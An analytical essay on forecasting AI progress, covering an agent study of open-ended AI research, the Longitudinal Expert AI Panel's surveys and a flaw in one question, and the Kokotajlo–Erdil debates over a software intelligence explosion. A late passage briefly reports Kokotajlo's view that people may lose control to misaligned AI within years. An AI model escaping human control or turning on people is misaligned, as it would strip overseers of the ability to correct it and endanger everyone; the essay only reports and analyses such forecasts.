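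A doubling of the pace of research is also compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about bottlenecks. If AI did half of the work 100 times as fast and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 1.98 times as fast. However fast AI did its half, research could not go more than twice as fast unless AI also sped up some of the other half. A further large acceleration would therefore be stronger evidence against their view than the doubling.

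The prediction that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI has held up poorly. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the announcement in the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter, noting that Google had not released the code and that its "single prompt" was thousands of lines long. But they accepted that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

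Benchmark scores are rising as the joint statement predicted, and METR found that scores on many benchmarks in its index were already close to the maximum. The statement also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". AI's mastery of mathematics, which Patel cites as a model for AI research, makes this prediction look doubtful, at least if mathematics counts as science.

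Kapoor and Narayanan have since tested the part of AI research they think is hardest to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the AI model, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the two results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

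The agents did all the engineering without help, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often on the basis of small or artificial datasets. They left more than half of their credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their work, they added caveats instead of changing direction. This resembles the world in which AI does most research tasks but people supply the ideas.

The sample was tiny. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. A second model repeated most of the failures on one question, but the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, call the findings tentative and say it is unclear whether AI needs to be able to do open-ended research to improve itself.

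Narayanan still defends the normal-technology view, most recently in October on The Ezra Klein Show (*Intelligence Isn’t Power*, 2026). But he now states an exception prominently. In his July keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. He takes that possibility seriously but does not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

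The study of open-ended research could have supplied one of the shared measurements that the joint statement promised, but none of the study's 24 authors had co-written *AI 2027*. Kapoor and Narayanan say they would like adversarial collaborators on the core team for future rounds.

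## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Narayanan also co-wrote the first report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with Tetlock, Karger and others. The Forecasting Research Institute has run LEAP since June 2025, surveying the same people about once a month. They forecast alone, without debating each other. When the institute repeats a question, the answers show how far estimates move as evidence accumulates without a joint review.

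### Who answers, and how the institute scores them

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three surveys, or waves. They were 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public.

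The experts who agreed to take part differed somewhat from those the institute invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the invited group, and only 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18%. Reweighting the answers for these differences barely changed the main results. The four kinds of expert also gave similar answers. This is surprising because company researchers and academics in Field's interviews saw the obstacles to automated AI research very differently, though only 20 of the 76 industry members on the panel worked at the five best-known AI companies.

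Each survey wave has five or six questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on it, and the median superforecaster spends 90. The institute pays experts about $167 a survey and adds prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations.

Public data will settle many of the questions, some within months. Where there is no agreed measure, the institute plans to use the panel's later answers. For example, it asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting what others believed at the time. LEAP rewards them for predicting what the panel will believe after events have happened, so a mistake that everyone shares today won't necessarily earn points. But forecasters still have to guess how their colleagues will interpret those events.

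### From summer 2025 to spring 2026

In the first wave, the institute asked how much AI would affect society by 2040. Members spread their probabilities over the levels of a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. The institute repeated the question in Wave 8, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, and gives figures for the public as well:

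| Mean expected level | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because superforecasters raised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did. In the 2022 tournament, the gap on AI extinction had narrowed because the experts became less worried.

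The halving of the gap could be due to chance, because the gap was small to begin with and individual answers were unstable. About 15% of people rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 0.9 levels. With at most 60 superforecasters in the comparison, the change in the gap then has a standard error of about 0.13, and the observed change of 0.19 is only one and a half times that. The rise within each group is about three times its own standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

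The scale also measures impact, not takeoff. Electricity is Kapoor and Narayanan's example of a normal technology, so someone who moves from level 7 to level 8 may still expect no sharp acceleration. Level 10 is the closest to what a takeoff might produce. In Wave 8, experts gave it an average probability of 11% and superforecasters 8.5%.

In 2022, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but by Wave 8 they expected some milestones sooner. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise artificial general intelligence before 2100. If it does, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

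### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's first wave also included a question closer to takeoff, which described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks. In the "slow" one, it is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems in new ways. In the original report, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

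The Forecasting Research Institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure she will win.

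An invented case shows how far apart the two can be. Alice gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would choose it even if it did not. Bob gives rapid progress a 30% chance, but expects only 50% of the panel to recognise it, and 9% to choose it wrongly. Their best predictions of the vote are:

Alice: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%

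Bob: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 9% = 21.3%

Treating these answers as probabilities would make Alice seem twice as confident in rapid progress as she is, and would hide that Bob thinks it three times as likely as she does. It can also understate confidence, since someone certain of rapid progress would still expect a few colleagues to vote differently.

Bouchard raised this point on 20 November 2025, ten days after the report came out, and titotal, who had found errors in the AI 2027 model, raised it with the institute. By 2 December the institute had corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The correction didn't change the survey responses, however, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread the question. If others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, the 23% mixes answers to two different questions.

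One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard and defended the question on the grounds that a prediction about the panel's vote can earn a prize for accuracy. The author also accepted the criticism that the report should have said "best matching", since members had to choose among three scenarios even if none fitted. Bouchard thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious for 2030. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. According to the author, some members thought AI had already reached that level. If people disagree this much about present AI, they may also disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and the scoring depends on their votes.

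### Rapid progress and AI research

Later waves use the scenarios more cleanly by asking members to suppose that one of them has happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030. That is more than double the recent rate, but far below the 19% that even Christiano's slow takeoff requires. The median expert also sees a one-in-ten chance that growth will be 10% or more.

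The scenario matters more for forecasts of disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Members on both sides wrote that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one on that scale occurred.

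In late 2025 the institute devoted Wave 4 to the idea that AI-driven research could set off an explosion in capabilities. The main questions covered coding benchmarks, hiring, company valuations and data centres, which are possible causes or signs of an acceleration. The institute did not directly ask for the probability of an acceleration in these questions, although METR (2025) had done so in its pilot.

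The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups usually gave similar numbers, but for conflicting reasons. Some members attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble. Others expected AI agents to raise revenue enormously without requiring more staff. Members who reason so differently can agree on a valuation for 2026 and still disagree completely about takeoff.

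The median expert in this wave expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader commented that this was five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three of the 15, so the jump was smaller than it appeared from the percentages.

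However, the wider record points the same way. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts with what happened. In the first wave, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student days. AI scored 94% by September 2026. The panel's median expert also gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

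Todd finds that both superforecasters and experts underestimated recent AI progress, and that superforecasters did so by more. He is a member of the panel and chose which forecasts to review. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, had found the two groups about equally accurate across the 2022 tournament's resolved questions. Forecasters' large errors were about what AI could do, and Todd credits them with correctly expecting little effect on employment and economic output so far.

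### How much of the spread is disagreement

A wide range of forecasts can mean that experts contradict each other, or that each of them is unsure. Murphy and colleagues separated the two by asking for ranges as well as central estimates. A member might say that AI will assist with 18% of working hours in 2030, with a one-in-four chance of less than 9% and a one-in-four chance of more than 28%. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, pooled the curves, and divided the variance of the result into two parts:

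total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean forecasts

Suppose the forecasts from half the experts each have a mean of 10%, those from the other half each have a mean of 20%, and every forecast has a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance within each forecast is 5² = 25. Both means are 5 points from the overall mean of 15%, so the variance between experts is also 25, and each source accounts for half of the total variance.

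In the panel's actual results, across all the questions that asked for ranges, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and differences between experts for 51%. A joint review that brought everyone to the same mean without making anyone more certain would therefore remove only about half of the variation.

The share of variation in forecasts that comes from differences between experts varies with the question and the date. For working hours, it was 35% for 2025 and 47% for 2030. For sales of drugs discovered with AI, it fell from 59% for 2030 to 52% for 2040. These shares depend on the shape of the fitted curves, especially at the extremes. They also come from questions about quantities such as drug sales and electricity use, so they may not hold for questions about a takeoff.

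### Whether economists disagree about speed or effects

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) broke disagreement down differently. They surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, using scenarios like LEAP's, but asked directly how probable each one was. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Respondents also forecast economic growth and other outcomes, first overall and then under each scenario.

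These answers make it possible to tell why two overall forecasts differ. Take three invented economists who all expect growth of 2% unless the rapid scenario arrives:

| | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth if it arrives | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Emil | 40% | 4% | 2.8% |
| Farah | 20% | 10% | 3.6% |

Dana and Emil disagree about how fast AI will progress, while Dana and Farah disagree about what it would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found that experts' differences over long-run outcomes came mainly from the second kind of disagreement. Differences between the groups were also small compared with disagreement within them.

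One reason may be that many economists expect even very capable AI to have modest effects. Their median forecast of annual growth was 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. Someone with those views who learned that the rapid scenario had occurred would raise their growth forecast by only about one percentage point.

The finding is consistent with METR's pilot, where experts and superforecasters who assumed the same acceleration still expected very different consequences. But the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, while the long-run forecasts extend to 2050. If one economist thinks rapid progress will then level off and another thinks it will lead to an intelligence explosion, they will forecast different growth under the same scenario. The calculation counts this as disagreement about economic effects, although they disagree about takeoff. A joint review would have to cover what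 each of them expects AI to be able to do after 2030.

### What may have moved the panel

LEAP's experts and superforecasters moved closer together on AI's impact without being asked to argue, while eight weeks of argument in 2023 had barely moved the sceptics. Events might therefore narrow disagreements that argument can't. Todd's comparison provides a plausible explanation. If superforecasters had underestimated AI more than the experts had, the same news should have surprised them more and raised their forecasts further.

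The comparison is weak, though, because the 2023 researchers chose people for their extreme disagreement about catastrophe, whereas LEAP's two groups started close together on a broad question about impact. LEAP also had no control group. Its members read the same news, and the institute publishes their forecasts, so a superforecaster could have seen in November 2025 that the experts expected a greater impact and moved towards them. Copying could explain why the superforecasters moved further than the experts, but it would not by itself explain why the experts also moved up, away from the superforecasters' earlier average.

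The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first two waves, and those who stayed may follow AI more closely than those who left.

The public's answers are another reason for caution. Over the same nine months, the public's average rose by only 0.07, and the gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. Events did not make everyone's answers converge, perhaps because people paid different amounts of attention to them or drew different conclusions.

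Convergence also did not protect the forecasts from surprises. In Wave 8, experts and superforecasters gave median forecasts of 3.4 and 3.5 hours for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The institute could test the effect of argument directly, because it already has a large panel and baseline forecasts from each member. It could randomly assign members to discuss a question with someone who disagrees, to see only the published forecasts, or simply to follow the news. If all three groups then answered the same question again, the differences between them would show how much argument changes forecasts beyond the effect of the news.

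## Kokotajlo and Erdil from 2023 to 2026

LEAP's surveys compare the averages of large groups, whereas Kokotajlo and Erdil are two individuals who have argued with each other in public since 2023. Each has restated his forecast several times, so an observer can see who changed his forecast, by how much, and the reason he gave. Their first exchange was about timelines, and their latest, in November 2026, was mostly about takeoff.

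### The 2023 dialogue

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had the two men and Cotra discuss their disagreement in writing for three hours. They forecast when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Habryka, in *AI Timelines*, gives these medians:

| | Employer at the time | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 4 years |
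| Cotra | Open Philanthropy | 13 years |
| Erdil | Epoch AI | 40 years |

Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model, which estimates how much computing power a developer would need to train an AI that could replace remote workers, and when someone will have that much. Kokotajlo's estimate of the requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower, partly because he gave less weight to comparisons with the human brain. Cotra expected companies to be able to scale up for another three or four years by spending more, after which they would need new chip factories and progress would slow. She put a 25% chance on such an AI arriving before the slowdown, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

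Erdil objected to relying on the model at all. He gave it a 50% chance of including most of what mattered, and said he would more or less agree with Cotra if he were sure that it did. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear route to such an AI and expected a much longer wait. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of such an AI within 40 years is 85% if the model is right and 15% if it is wrong. Weighting the two cases equally gives 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 15% = 50%, so the median is 40 years. Someone who gives the model a 50% chance of being right can therefore have a median three times as long as Cotra's.

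They also disagreed about how to account for delays. Erdil thought forecasters should multiply their estimates, since projects take longer than people expect even when they try to allow for this. Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. He argued that people underestimate how long things take when they imagine a series of steps, and that nobody looking at a steady trend in computer chips would halve its slope to be safe.

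When Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 more years after 2030 rather than three or 300, Erdil said he was giving "the betting odds I would accept based on intuition". He put a one-in-three chance on more than 75 years and one in five on more than 175. Betting odds have the advantage that they can reflect doubts no model includes. But a critic can't inspect the inputs behind them and correct one, as titotal did with the AI 2027 model.

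None of the three participants gave a new median at the end of the dialogue. They all approved a summary of where they differed, so the dialogue helped them understand each other but did not lead them to agree on a median.

### Six steps to AGI

The most informative part came last. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in six stages, and each of them estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to that stage:

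| Stage, with its date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A model better than GPT-4 (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. A popular general-purpose agent (mid-2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model that plays some new games decently at once (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI companies' researchers are about twice as productive (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
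| 5. AI does basically all of a company's AI research (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI (mid-2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Over the first four stages, the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil grows from 44 percentage points to 60, but their odds change by similar factors. Kokotajlo goes from 1:1 to 9:1, a combined likelihood ratio of 9, and Erdil goes from 6:94 to 30:70, a ratio of about 6.7. They roughly agreed on how strong the evidence from these events would be, but started from different probabilities. Someone who looked only at the percentages would have thought they were interpreting the events in opposite ways.

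By contrast, the fifth stage barely affects Kokotajlo's estimate but raises Erdil's from 30% to 95%, a likelihood ratio of about 44. This surprised Cotra, because an AI might do AI research well and still be poor at other work. Erdil explained that he had taken the stage to mean that AI could run the whole laboratory. If it could do only the research, his estimate would be far below 95% and might hardly rise at all. Kokotajlo and Erdil were still arguing about this step three years later.

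In a later comment, Kokotajlo judged that the world had reached roughly the fourth stage, some months later than in the scenario. In 2023, Kokotajlo and Erdil had given probabilities of 90% and 30%, respectively, for AGI by 2027 if the world reached that stage. Their probabilities in November 2026 were lower, but for a more demanding event.

### Who moved, and why

Kokotajlo's date has changed little. In early 2025 he still gave 2027 as his median for AGI, and after that he moved it back by up to three years and then partly forward again. Erdil's has come forward by more than two decades:

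| When he gave it | What he was forecasting | Erdil's median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years, or about 2065 |
| 2025, to Barnett | AI able to do any job that people could do remotely | 30 years, or about 2055 |
| 2025, to Patel | AI able to do literally everything that people can do remotely | About 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

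The two answers from 2025 concern nearly the same thing but differ by ten years, as much as his entire first revision. This is about as precise as betting odds can be expected to be, so a change of a few years in such a median carries little information.

Whether the pair have converged depends on the measure. In 2023 their medians were 36 years apart, and one was ten times the other. Kokotajlo now thinks that companies will slightly more likely than not fully automate AI research in 2027, about 13 years before Erdil's median for full automation. The gap in years has shrunk by almost two thirds. But roughly one year against 14 is still a ratio of more than ten. (Full automation is also the harder milestone, so the comparison is rough.)

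Erdil attributes his first revision mainly to a change in how much he expected AI companies to earn. In a podcast looking back on the dialogue, he and Barnett discuss his 2023 guess that a leading AI company might earn about $30 billion a year within ten years. By 2025 he found OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 plausible. He had also guessed that AI might take five years to reach an Olympiad gold medal in mathematics, but it took less than two. He thought this error mattered much less, since mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy and mathematics is one of many inputs to technology.

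He did not move further because AI had improved much more slowly at carrying out plans, adapting to changes and doing simple tasks competently. He expected such abilities to be hard to automate because nearly every human has them, which suggests evolution spent a long time refining them. Chess ability varies enormously between people, so evolution probably did not refine it, and computers overtook the best players decades ago.

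Matthew Barnett, then Erdil's colleague at Epoch AI, asked why someone whose updates all go in one direction should not make the full update at once. An ideal reasoner can't predict the direction of their next revision. Erdil answered that he had not revised his view often enough to show a bias. The objection is now somewhat stronger, because his estimates have since moved to earlier dates again. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row towards earlier dates would happen one time in eight, so the pattern is a reason to suspect bias but hardly proof of it.

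Cotra's timelines also shortened substantially. In a comment on the old dialogue, she said that AI agents were mastering tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. But she had also expected to have a personal assistant good enough to book her flights by then, and the lack of one kept her from shortening her timelines further. She said that if both had happened, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's.

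None of the three credited the dialogue itself with changing their forecast. Kokotajlo later ran versions of the scenario exercise with other people, possibly as a result of the dialogue. They told him that having to write out their own median scenario was more valuable than the discussion, so he mostly dropped the discussion in later rounds.

Inside information does not explain much of this disagreement either. In 2023 Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and Erdil at an outside research organisation. By November 2026 Erdil was at Google DeepMind and Kokotajlo no longer worked at an AI company, but neither had adopted the other's view.

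### The conversation of November 2026

Kokotajlo and Erdil were due to appear before an audience in October 2026, on a Jane Street panel in San Francisco with Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Patel carried a sponsor's notice for the panel in September. Ron Minsky of Jane Street was to host it as a follow-up to the 2011 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Published accounts of what the panellists said are hard to find, so it is unclear whether any of them changed their views.

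Patel's conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil came out on 27 November. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on much more than he had thought. Erdil said at the start that they differed mainly in how much they believed in a software-only singularity, also called a software intelligence explosion.

Kokotajlo thinks that companies are close to fully automating AI research, and that once they do, progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot. He expects present weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly as progress accelerates. He gave some of his evidence for this acceleration in 2023, when he estimated that his team at OpenAI could go about ten times faster with AI engineers that worked at ten times human speed. He also thought that better algorithms accounted for around half of past progress, and that plenty of easy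 improvements remained.

Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify high confidence in the feedback loop. In 2023 he estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute about once a year, well below the contribution of extra computing power. The loop's effect depends heavily on whether the improvements last. At that rate, fitting ten years of algorithmic progress into one year would multiply effective compute by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the easy improvements ran out after three doublings, effective compute would grow by a factor of eight, which AI companies have often achieved by buying more chips.

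### How large the difference is

Patel summarized the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as about 20% for Erdil and more than 50% for Kokotajlo. In the conversation, Erdil said 10 to 20% over the next three years. The summary therefore uses the top of Erdil's range and ends the forecast period almost a year earlier than he did.

Erdil's range is odds of 1:9 to 1:4. Kokotajlo's odds are at least 1:1, so they are at least four times Erdil's higher figure and nine times his lower one. It would take two to three bits of evidence to move Erdil to 50%. In 2023 Cotra had described the difference between her 25% and Kokotajlo's 50% as "literally one bit of evidence", and added that one bit is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about. (Strictly, going from 25% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 3, or about 1.6 bits.)

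Patel says both men agree that the difference is not huge. They are right by the standards of this field, where the two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk finished with odds about 200 times apart.

The outcome will also be weak evidence of which of them was the better judge. If their forecasts are 50% for Kokotajlo and 20% for Erdil, an onlooker who initially trusts them equally should give Kokotajlo's view a 71% chance of being the better one after an explosion. If there is no explosion, the onlooker should give Erdil's view a 62% chance.

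The difference matters in practice for some decisions but not others. Based on their estimates, Kokotajlo and Erdil would both support a precaution worth taking at a 5% risk, but they would disagree about one that makes sense only above 30%.

### What they would do about it

They agree that, whichever figure is right, the world needs a sensible plan and does not have one. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty to make superintelligence go well. Kokotajlo helped write such a plan, *AI 2040*, which Lawfare describes as a scenario in which the United States and China become extremely open with each other about AI research so that neither has to race.

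Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel's subtitle for the episode, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", fits that position. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless governments or others slow the AI companies down substantially. When Patel said that Kokotajlo expected everyone to be dead by then, Kokotajlo corrected him.

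A lower probability of an explosion makes waiting look safer, so part of this dispute follows from the first one. The rest comes from a separate disagreement about how future AIs will treat people once the AIs far outnumber and outthink them. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. This disagreement concerns the probability of catastrophe given a takeoff, so it could remain even if they settled every question about software.

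### Their predictions for 2027

Patel closed by asking for predictions and summarized Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027. That sounds firmer than Kokotajlo's opening estimate, which gave only slightly better than even odds that AI research would be automated that year. If those odds are 55%, and the chance of a sharp acceleration afterwards is 70% (an invented figure), the chance of both is 39%. The chance of superintelligence in 2027 would be lower still, because the acceleration would need time to produce it.

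| By the end of 2027 | Kokotajlo | Erdil | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Expects it | Thinks it unlikely | Strong evidence for Kokotajlo | Weak evidence for Erdil |
| AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop | Follows from superintelligence | Expects it | Little evidence either way | Both were too optimistic |
| AI that can control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed | Probably follows from superintelligence | Expects it | Little evidence either way | Both were probably too optimistic |

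Only the first prediction distinguishes well between their views, and it would give stronger evidence by coming true than by failing. If Kokotajlo gives superintelligence in 2027 a 50% chance and Erdil gives it 5% (these numbers are also invented), its arrival that year would favour Kokotajlo's view by ten to one, while its absence would favour Erdil's by 1.9 to one. Erdil's 2040 median won't help distinguish their views for years.

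The prediction about games could become a better test if it limited practice time, which would clarify how quickly Erdil expects AI to learn. In 2023 Kokotajlo asked Erdil to imagine an AI that had trained on other kinds of game and became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards Kokotajlo's view. He now expects AI to beat any game within about a year, but still has a median of 2040. If he means that AI will learn unfamiliar games as quickly as people do, he already expects the evidence that he once said would change his mind, and his median should reflect it. The prediction has little to do with the 2023 crux if he means that AI will win after enormous amounts of practice.

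The main crux can be tested only after research is automated. If AI took over nearly all the research at some company in 2027, but progress from a roughly fixed stock of computing power then sped up only slightly, Kokotajlo would have been right about the date of automation but wrong that it would greatly speed up progress, which is the step Erdil doubts. If research isn't automated in 2027, that step will remain untested that year.

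Kokotajlo and Erdil have tried a test of this kind before. By Kokotajlo's account, the two once agreed over dinner to watch for when AI assistants could replace the engineers who would build his experiments. Kokotajlo expected this within four years, and Erdil did not expect it within 15. Whoever was wrong would move towards the other's view. In Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 study of open-ended research, AI agents did all the engineering without help, so Kokotajlo seems to have been right, or nearly so. But the test concerned engineering, and the two now disagree about whether automated research is self-reinforcing.

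### Patel as a listener

Patel changed his mind two weeks before the conversation appeared. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his essay of 13 November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He revised his view of takeoff as well as his timeline, because he also came to believe that automated research would fit a great deal of progress into one year.

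Patel attributes the change, which took about three months, to debating the question with people on and off his podcast and to watching AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. He is much more specific about the second, and calls the speed of progress in mathematics "a really important update". Two years earlier he had asked the head of Anthropic why language models, with all their knowledge, did not make discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours. Patel estimated that the text they generated was equivalent to about 4,000 years of full-time human thought.

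The mathematician objects that proof is only part of mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI companies don't need it to, because much of their progress has come from combining existing ideas. He cites a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. In a follow-up, Patel cites a study he paid for that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so an AI that could do their job could presumably do both too.

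The influence of the debates on Patel is hard to separate from that of the mathematical results. On 11 September he released *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. An interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown followed six days later and partly covered what progress in mathematics implies for AI that improves itself. Argument may have persuaded Patel that the mathematical results were relevant, and so raised the likelihood ratio he gave them, while the results supplied the evidence.

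He also heard some arguments more than others. The essay thanks Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the research and writing. Patel released two interviews only after the essay, one with Kokotajlo and Erdil and one with Christiano, who gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Neither broadcast can have caused the change, although he may have spoken to the guests earlier.

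Erdil had seen the same progress in mathematics but drew a much weaker conclusion, because he thought in 2025 that automating mathematics would add little to the economy. Patel's argument does not depend on the economic value of mathematics, because he treats it as a preview of how AI will do at AI research. This leaves open whether AI research is as easy to check as a proof, which they discussed in the last part of their November conversation.
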